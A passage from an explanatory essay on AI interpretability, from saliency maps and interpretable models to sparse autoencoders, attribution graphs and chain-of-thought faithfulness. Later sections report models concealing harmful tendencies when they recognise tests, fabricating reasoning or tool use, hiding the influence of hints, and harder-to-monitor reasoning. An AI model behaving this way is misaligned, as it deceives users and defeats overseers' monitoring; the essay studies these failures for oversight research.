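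More favorable results may partly reflect how the test was designed. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a system that recommends food to households, reports a correlation of 0.76 between Shapley values and the loss from removing a component. But the test removed components in the same way as the explanation method, and the paper warns that the result doesn't establish faithfulness in a stronger, causal sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes a similar problem with checking that attributions add up to the change in the output, because complete methods pass by definition.

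### Finding a fault and certifying that there is none

Attributions have nonetheless led to some important discoveries. Many of these concern shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data for a reason that won't hold in use. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. For many horse photographs, the heat maps highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the corner instead of the animal. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. When the researchers removed it, the classifier stopped recognising those horses, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The classifier was of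 an older type, not a deep network, but deep networks use shortcuts too.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did extremely well on X-rays from the same sources as the training data and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted text markers at the edges of the images and the position of patients' shoulders. These features differed between the collections that supplied the positive and negative examples, so a network could score well by recognising the source of an image. The researchers then altered such details and confirmed that the predictions changed.

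In both cases the heat map only suggested where to look, and an experiment on the model showed whether the suggestion was right. The map's faithfulness therefore matters much less. If a map wrongly points to a copyright tag, the researchers remove the tag, see no change and have lost little time. Attributions also help people follow the advice to run the network many times, because they first have to think of the right thing to vary, and few people would have thought of a copyright tag. An engineer whose robot brakes on an empty pavement could use a saliency map in the same way. If the map highlights a shadow, she can add shadows to other images and see whether the robot brakes.

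An innocent-looking explanation does not prove that nothing is wrong. Suppose that one network in five relies on a shortcut, that a team's methods reveal 60% of these, and that experiments rule out every false alarm. If the team examines a network and finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut falls from 20% to about 9%, which is useful to know but far from proof that the network is safe. In practice, nobody knows what share of shortcuts the methods reveal, because nobody can count the ones that every method missed. If the company has built its model to deceive the methods, that share could be close to zero, and a clean explanation would then be almost no evidence of safety.

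## Understanding the mechanism itself

Post-hoc methods only estimate what a decision depended on. Some researchers avoid estimating by building interpretable models, which people can follow from input to output. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, which means examining the internal activity of an ordinary trained network to find which steps produce its behaviour. Both approaches bear on premise 2, the first by replacing the opaque network and the second by trying to make it less opaque.

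### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for interpretable models. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would amount to the model itself, so we could use the explanation and drop the black box.
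2. Any other explanation is wrong about some decisions, and we can't tell which ones.
3. So we can't rely on the explanation, or on the black box it is supposed to justify.
4. An interpretable model is its own explanation, and a faithful one, because people can read the calculation itself.
5. Such a model is often just as accurate.
6. So we should use interpretable models for serious decisions.

The first step is sound if an explanation is, as Rudin uses the word, a second model that imitates the whole of the original. But a statement about a single decision can be completely true even if it leaves out too much to replace the model. A counterfactual about one late payment, for example, is a fact about one refusal, though it wouldn't help a credit agency score the next customer.

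Rudin separately objects to explanations that leave out too much. She shows two heat maps of one photograph, the first offered as evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the second as evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, because a map of the relevant pixels doesn't show how the network uses them.

Rudin illustrates the second step of her argument with an explanation that is right 90% of the time and so wrong 10% of the time. How much those errors matter depends on who receives the explanation. An engineer can check it by experiment, as with the horse classifier's copyright tag. A judge who reads that a program rated a defendant as high-risk because of his age can't run such a test. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for people in the judge's position and much weaker for engineers.

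Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that used race, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that an approximation can reproduce a program's predictions from different inputs. COMPAS might depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. She also notes that court staff must enter more than 130 items per form. If they mistype 1% of the items, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

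On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules do about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A machine-learning algorithm found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding.

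But COMPAS isn't a deep network, or even a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin herself says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. In Burrell's terms, it is opaque because it is secret. The example therefore shows that a readable rule can replace a secret formula, but it doesn't show whether one can replace a deep network.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

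Medicine has a better example of what readability can catch. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate method. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, the networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.77.

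A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their risk.

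The networks had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they chose logistic regression, a less accurate model, because they couldn't tell what *else* the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The researchers' choice is an example of premise 1 in practice.

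Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A score s converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

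The baseline β₀ is about −2.2, which means a risk of 10%. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient of 86, so if every other term were zero, her score would be −1.85 and her risk 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises her risk to about 30%. If she also has asthma and its term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), her risk drops to 24%, and a doctor who sees asthma listed as protective will object at once.

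An expert can repair the model just as simply, by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't bias the predictions overall. The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. These patterns went unnoticed in the 1990s study.

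The model displayed the effect of asthma, but the doctors could recognise a fault only because they knew that asthma is dangerous for these patients. When the age curve jumped at 86, Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether doctors treat very old patients differently or the jump was an artefact. Whether the asthma term is a mistake also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive. A person can therefore have a perfectly faithful explanation and still need to ask whether the calculation suits the decision.

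The additive model had an AUC of 0.858 on this dataset, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 to 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison doesn't include a new neural network. Earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they may still have scored slightly higher than the additive model.

Readability was harder to maintain on a larger problem. To predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 features, and the model ended up with 4,456 terms. Each term can be read on its own, but nobody is likely to read them all, so the researchers examined three patients and listed the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk.

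### What readability costs on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose accuracy to be interpretable, especially when the data are tables in which each column means something, such as age or blood pressure. She explains this with the *Rashomon set*, all the models about as accurate as the best one. If the data allow many different models to do almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. An accurate, interpretable model is therefore likely to exist, but somebody still has to test whether one does for a given problem.

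Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, ran a large test of this kind. They compared ten kinds of model at identifying people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. One was an explainable boosting machine, which has the same additive form as Caruana's model. After they removed two inputs that tend to follow from a heart diagnosis, such as a chest scan, all ten models had an AUC between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The readable model scored 0.8430 and processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second. The best model, a large pretrained network, scored 0.8440 and took 19 minutes to process the same number. Putting the two inputs back raised every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the choice of model.

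The same study found that readability helps more in diagnosing a fault than in repairing it. At a fixed threshold, the readable model detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. Deleting the terms for sex closed only part of the gap, because other features acted as proxies for sex. Editing the terms and then adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Separate thresholds for men and women did equally well, and also worked for opaque boosted trees, which nobody can edit this way.

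Competitions that reward small gains in accuracy look less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Combinations of many different models did best, and these are about as hard to interpret as a system can be. With enough tuning, deep networks equalled or beat boosted trees, and pretrained networks led on small datasets. However, the leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a method from chess that counts how often one model beats another and ignores the margin, so a model could lead by winning most comparisons by a thousandth of a point.

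Readable models also vary a good deal in performance and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen kinds on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. Models designed to be as small as possible took much longer to train.

Some of these models may be called readable without being so. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the shapes they learn for pairs of features are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what they already know. Koike's alternative forces each shape to be a smooth, lopsided hill. On six datasets, it came close to the accuracy of the more irregular models, which suggests that making the shapes clearer sacrifices little accuracy.

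For tabular data, then, organisations that avoid deep networks can usually get readable reasons with little or no loss of accuracy. In line with this evidence, Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Both are more lenient than premise 1, since they allow an opaque system when no interpretable model does as well.

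### Images, concept bottlenecks and robot control

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that deep networks have a clear advantage on raw data such as photographs and sound. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about a few pixels would explain nothing. Rudin and colleagues argue that image networks can still be interpretable, in a different sense of the word, without losing accuracy.

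One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, called prototypes. It might match a bird's head to the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow and its throat to another's, then add up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they come from. The network does use this sum to identify the bird, so the explanation is faithful to that step. But a deep network still computes each similarity, and the explanation doesn't show whether it compared the heads' colour, their shape or the leaves behind them.

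A concept bottleneck model goes further by forcing the decision through a list of concepts that people understand. A deep network g turns the image x into scores for the concepts, and a simple formula f turns those scores into the answer:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

For a skin lesion, the concepts might include an irregular border and several colours. If a dermatologist sees that the network has scored the border wrongly, she can correct the score and recalculate the diagnosis. As with a delivery robot's list of pedestrians, the network that produces the scores stays opaque, but people can check its output before it affects the decision.

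Experts usually choose the concepts in advance, and accuracy drops if they leave out an important one. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method meant to improve both accuracy and explanations. Engineers Ireland reports that Antonio De Santis of the Polytechnic University of Milan led the team that developed it. According to Digital Watch's *New AI method improves transparency in computer vision models*, a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating a network's internal features, picks out concepts that the network has already learned. A language model that can process images then describes them in words. Each prediction uses at most five concepts, according to a summary on daily.dev. In tests on images of bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other concept bottlenecks but less accurate than black boxes.

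The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which happens when the scores carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Doctors often lay a ruler next to a lesion that worries them. Suppose the network scores an irregular border at 0.9 if there is a ruler in the picture and 0.8 if there isn't, and the formula diagnoses melanoma above 0.85. The dermatologist sees a high score for an irregular border in both cases, but the diagnosis depends on the ruler. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but it would also treat a slightly irregular border like a very irregular one. Limiting each prediction to five concepts reduces the opportunity for leakage but doesn't rule it out. The MIT method also depends on the language model naming each feature correctly, and a feature named "irregular border" might respond to rulers as well.

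Readable robot control is less advanced. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues included among ten open challenges interpretable reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a readable policy by trial and error. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues had trained a decision tree to play a version of the video game Pong by imitating a network, and had used a computer to prove that the tree was robust. But their tree received the positions of the ball and the paddle as numbers. A robot in a kitchen receives pixels, so it would first need a perception network, which would be as opaque as any other network.

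### Why one unit has several meanings

Companies already use large networks that nobody designed to be interpretable, and they have no equally good alternative for speech, text and camera images. The only way to understand these networks is to analyze their internal parts, which is difficult partly because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed a reason in 2022 and demonstrated it in very small networks. A network has to represent many more concepts than it has units, but almost all of those concepts are absent from any one sentence. It can therefore represent each concept as a pattern across several units and let the patterns overlap. They called this superposition. Two units are enough for three concepts:

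| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1 | 0 |
| Castle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cough | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The value of unit 1 depends on all three concepts, so it is ambiguous by itself. A concept's measured strength is the sum of the two unit values, each multiplied by the corresponding number in that concept's pattern, with a negative sum replaced by zero. If only "contract" is present, the unit values are 1 and 0, and the three measurements are 1, 0 and 0. If "contract" and "castle" are both present, the unit values are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two concepts measures 0.5, which is weaker but still recognisable. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and both units are zero, just as when no concept is present. Superposition works well as long as few concepts occur together.

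In a real network, nobody knows the patterns beforehand. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much wider network that takes the first network's activations a and reconstructs them from a large set of features f:

f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. With three features, an autoencoder trained on the two units above could recover the patterns for contract, castle and cough. In 2024 Anthropic extracted about 34 million features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

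People or language models name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a hypothesis, and it can easily be wrong about weaker activations, which are much more common.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features shows what a network represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with features that imitate what those parts compute, ran a prompt through this replacement, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones:

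contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

To get such a simple product, the researchers held fixed the model's attention, which determines the earlier words each step draws on. They then deleted the small contributions, leaving an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

In their best-known example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. The graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas and "capital" activating features for naming a capital, which together activated features for answering "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was probably using the memorised link as well.

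The researchers then tested this account on the original model. When they turned down the Texas features and inserted the California ones, taken from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With the Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the supposed middle step inside the network and got the answer they had predicted. A similar test for the two-sensor networks would be to look for a unit that counts the sensors, change its value, and check whether the output changes as it should.

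The method often failed. Lindsey and colleagues reported that they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. It doesn't show why the model attended to some words and not others, and it contains "error" entries for whatever the features failed to reproduce. In a companion study on a smaller model, the best replacement matched the original model's next word only about half the time. Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand the graphs for a prompt of tens of words. Each graph covers one piece of output, roughly a word. At two hours per graph, explaining a 500-word answer would take about half a year of full-time work, unless software can do most of it.

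The Dallas example refutes premise 2 as a general statement, because researchers did find out, at least in outline, why a deep network gave its answer. They also found that the model's own description of how it adds numbers was false. A weaker premise still stands, that nobody can yet explain most decisions completely or with reasonable effort.

### A disappointing test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the training examples. It compared detectors built from a few of the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies the network's raw activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The probe did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts,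 where the autoencoder detectors did noticeably worse. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features had therefore lost or scattered information that the raw activations contained. Autoencoders may have performed poorly only on this task, but the results led DeepMind's team to give research on them a lower priority.

In that test, the researchers already had a concept in mind and could label examples of it. A probe can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as relying on a copyright tag. Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are therefore better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. That seems right, and the MIT bottleneck uses a sparse autoencoder to discover concepts. A plain probe may be the better tool for an engineer who already suspects that a robot mistakes shadows for pedestrians.

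### Words that a model might have said

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers presented a method that needs no autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an internal state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. If h is the state at some layer and h_final is the state from which the model reads off its next word, they compute

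J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand prompts and all later positions in each of them. For a particular state, the lens then gives a score to every entry in the model's vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the model's own conversion from final states to words, norm rescales the state, and softmax turns the results into proportions. As with saliency maps, the calculation uses gradients. The averaging matters because a gradient from a single prompt would mix what a state generally means with the use that the model happened to make of it there.

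The lens often picks out words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, the model just counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done". When the model read search results containing an attacker's hidden instructions, the lens showed words that flagged the danger. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

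During some safety evaluations, words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model was representing the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had otherwise concealed. An auditor who looked only at the model's answers would have missed both the signs that it recognized a test and the tendencies it was concealing.

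Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens and describe the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. More importantly, it cannot read most of the model's processing. When the researchers suppressed everything the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, though it had trouble with complex reasoning. A decision that depends on those automatic inferences could leave little trace in the lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the technique.

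### Inside robot policies

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to robots. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and produces movements. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), several influential papers on learned robot control, including those on RT-1 and ALOHA, contained no analysis of internal representations.

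Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first framework for interpreting and steering these policies through their internals. They looked for activation patterns that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction, and strengthened those patterns while the policy was running. They could change how robots moved without retraining the policies, using OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical robot arm.

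*RoboIRS* (2026) describes a simple way of doing this. A classifier's learned weights supply a direction v, and the method adds a multiple of it to the policy's internal state h between two layers:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength, and the policy's own weights stay the same.

Steering proves that a direction can affect the robot's movement, but not that it caused a particular movement. Even if adding the pattern for "fast" makes an arm speed up, the arm may have sped up on an earlier run for a different reason. To find out whether the pattern was the cause, an engineer would have to read its value at the time, remove it in a rerun, and see whether the arm still sped up. She could investigate the robot that brakes on an empty pavement in the same way, by training a probe for pedestrians on the policy's activations, checking whether it responds to the shadow, and then removing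 that direction to see whether the braking stops. An end-to-end policy makes this research necessary, and it now looks feasible, at least for a concept that she has thought of in advance.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching to study how two more recent policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, process altered instructions. This technique copies internal values from one run into another and measures how the output changes, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California. The paper also reports a warning from Grant and colleagues about averaging a network's activations over all input positions before analysing them, which researchers often do. In the five policies Grant's team studied, averaging destroyed information that the movements depended on, even though the reconstructions still scored well. A model of a policy's internals could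 therefore seem accurate but omit information that controls the arm.

Robot policies also lack the word outputs that have helped researchers interpret language models. The Jacobian lens can describe a language model's internal states in words because the model outputs words. For a policy that outputs joint movements, the same calculation would give a list of movements, and someone would still have to work out what they were for.

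### How much assurance to expect

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined developers running something like a brain scan on a model before releasing it, to look for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that users could exploit. He feared that AI might become extremely powerful before such a scan was ready, and wanted governments and other companies to help speed up interpretability research.

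Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered a stronger claim a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubted that the methods could ever give high assurance about a very capable system. The tools always leave some of the computation unexplained, and the unexplained part could include a dangerous step. Researchers also can't easily show that something is absent from a network without a complete account of what the network contains. Nanda didn't want to abandon the field, since he thought even an imperfect look inside would make it harder for a system to deceive people. In December 2025 his team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to using partial understanding to help with specific safety problems.

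Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, because a method can detect most problems and still miss a deadly one. To test detection directly, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective in 2025 and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The result is encouraging, but the three successful teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much examining the internals helped. They also knew there was something to find.

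The July 2026 results brought Anthropic closer to Amodei's scan, since the lens revealed tendencies that the models' answers did not. But the results did not include the rate at which the lens misses problems, which anyone certifying a care robot would need to know. Nanda advises combining interpretability with other imperfect checks, including testing behaviour and reading the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

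## Whether a system's own account of its reasons can be believed

Researchers need special tools and hours of work to trace one answer through a network, but anyone can ask a language model, or a robot that contains one, for its reasons. If these explanations were reliable, premise 2 would be false for every machine that can talk. But a model learns to write explanations by imitating the ones people have written, so it could produce a convincing explanation without any information about what happened inside it.

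### Reasons written before the act and after it

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so an explanation can influence only what the model writes after it. Suppose a care robot refuses to hand over a bottle of pills, and its owner asks why. The reply comes after the refusal, so it can't have caused the refusal. The robot produces the reply in a new run of the network, using the owner's question and whatever record of the event it still has. The reply may still be correct, because an accurate account can be put together afterwards from evidence.

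A chain of thought comes before the act. If the robot first wrote that its owner had already taken two pills that morning, those words were among the inputs from which the network computed the refusal. They could therefore have helped to cause it, but they need not have. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a system with a formula, where o is what the system observes, z is the text it writes and a is its action:

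π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The system writes a text based on what it observes, such as a camera image, then chooses an action based on both the text and the observation. The observation can therefore determine the action directly, regardless of the text. To prevent this, a model would need each step of the text to depend only on the previous step, and the action to depend only on the final step. Ordinary models have no such restriction, so someone has to test whether the text affected the action.

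### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The method that traced "Dallas" to "Austin" also revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku does mental arithmetic. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum must end in 5, so it is 95.

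When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. They had found a different process inside it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

A user couldn't have discovered this from the reply. The schoolbook method does give 95, so she could have checked every step without finding a mistake. That would have shown that the steps support the answer, but not whether the model had used them to produce it. The description might have been true if the model had written out the carrying before giving the sum, because it could then have used the carried 1.

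Models can also invent the reasoning they write before giving an answer. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, Lindsey and colleagues compared how a model handled an easy problem and a hard one. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it actually computed the square root of 64. The hard problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning consistently changed to reach the new one.

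When it wasn't given a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation in that case, but said their method might have missed one. They also had a good idea of what they would find before they looked, so the examples don't show that the method would catch invented reasoning in general.

### Planted hints

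A simpler test doesn't require access to a model's internals. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and an honest account of the model's reasons should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They gave language models prompts that hinted at an answer, for example by claiming that an expert favoured it, or by ordering the options in the sample questions so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models changed their answers in response, but their chains of thought contained no mention of the hints.

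Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Companies have since developed reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that, in the same kind of test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

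Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. They measured

(answers that the hint changed and the text mentions it) / (answers that the hint changed)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in an average of 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models hadn't omitted it for brevity.

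Chen's team then rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but, according to Young, mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often made up false arguments for the wrong answer instead, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also cites cases in which a reasoning model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

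Young repeated the experiment with twelve reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on their size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Chen's study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

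The results also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For Young's main figures, another language model judged whether the reasoning *relied* on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
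|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time, but then often argued as if the opinion had played no part. A reader could tell from the professor's name that the model had read the hint, but not that the hint had changed the answer.

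Many users see a model's final answer but not its chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but that may be too strong, since the prompt asked the models to choose an answer but didn't ask them to justify it.

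Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it differently each time. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Either argument could seem sensible on its own. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on this test, but not entirely faithful.

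### What a missing hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. According to Exame, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

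For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option B first, find a decent argument for it and stop there. The written argument could then be a real cause of the answer, although the text leaves out why the model started with B. This omission hardly matters to a student who wants to know whether the argument for B is sound, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that wants to know whether its diagnostic assistant changes its answers to match senior doctors' opinions.

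Some explanations that don't mention the hint may also be accurate. Young counted a hint as influential whenever the answer changed to the hinted one, but an answer can change by chance when the wording of a prompt changes. With the hint about an earlier conversation, only 650 of about 6,000 answers changed this way, or 11%. If chance alone moved 2% of all answers to the hinted option (an invented figure), it would account for nearly a fifth of those 650 changes, and in those cases the model would have had no influence to report.

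### When a model can't do without the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is most informative when a model can't complete the task without it. The argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. For each word, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

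Hint experiments don't test this situation, because a model can follow a professor's opinion without any long calculation. Whether it mentions the professor therefore depends only on its tendency to reason aloud. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from the *need* to reason aloud, and note that the usual tests of faithfulness don't separate the two.

Some experimental evidence supports their argument. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scott Emmons and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate step into the chain of thought on problems that required such reasoning. The final answer changed to match, so the chain of thought helped cause the answer.

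But even a necessary chain of thought may not reveal everything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write down harmless steps and keep the incriminating ones internal, or use words in ways that people can't interpret. Training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable could make the text less faithful, and new designs might let models reason at length without writing anything. Some harmful acts take so little reasoning that a model may not need to write any of it down.

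What a model can do without writing out its reasoning also changes as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that misbehaviour had become harder to detect by reading the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time. OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more capable, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

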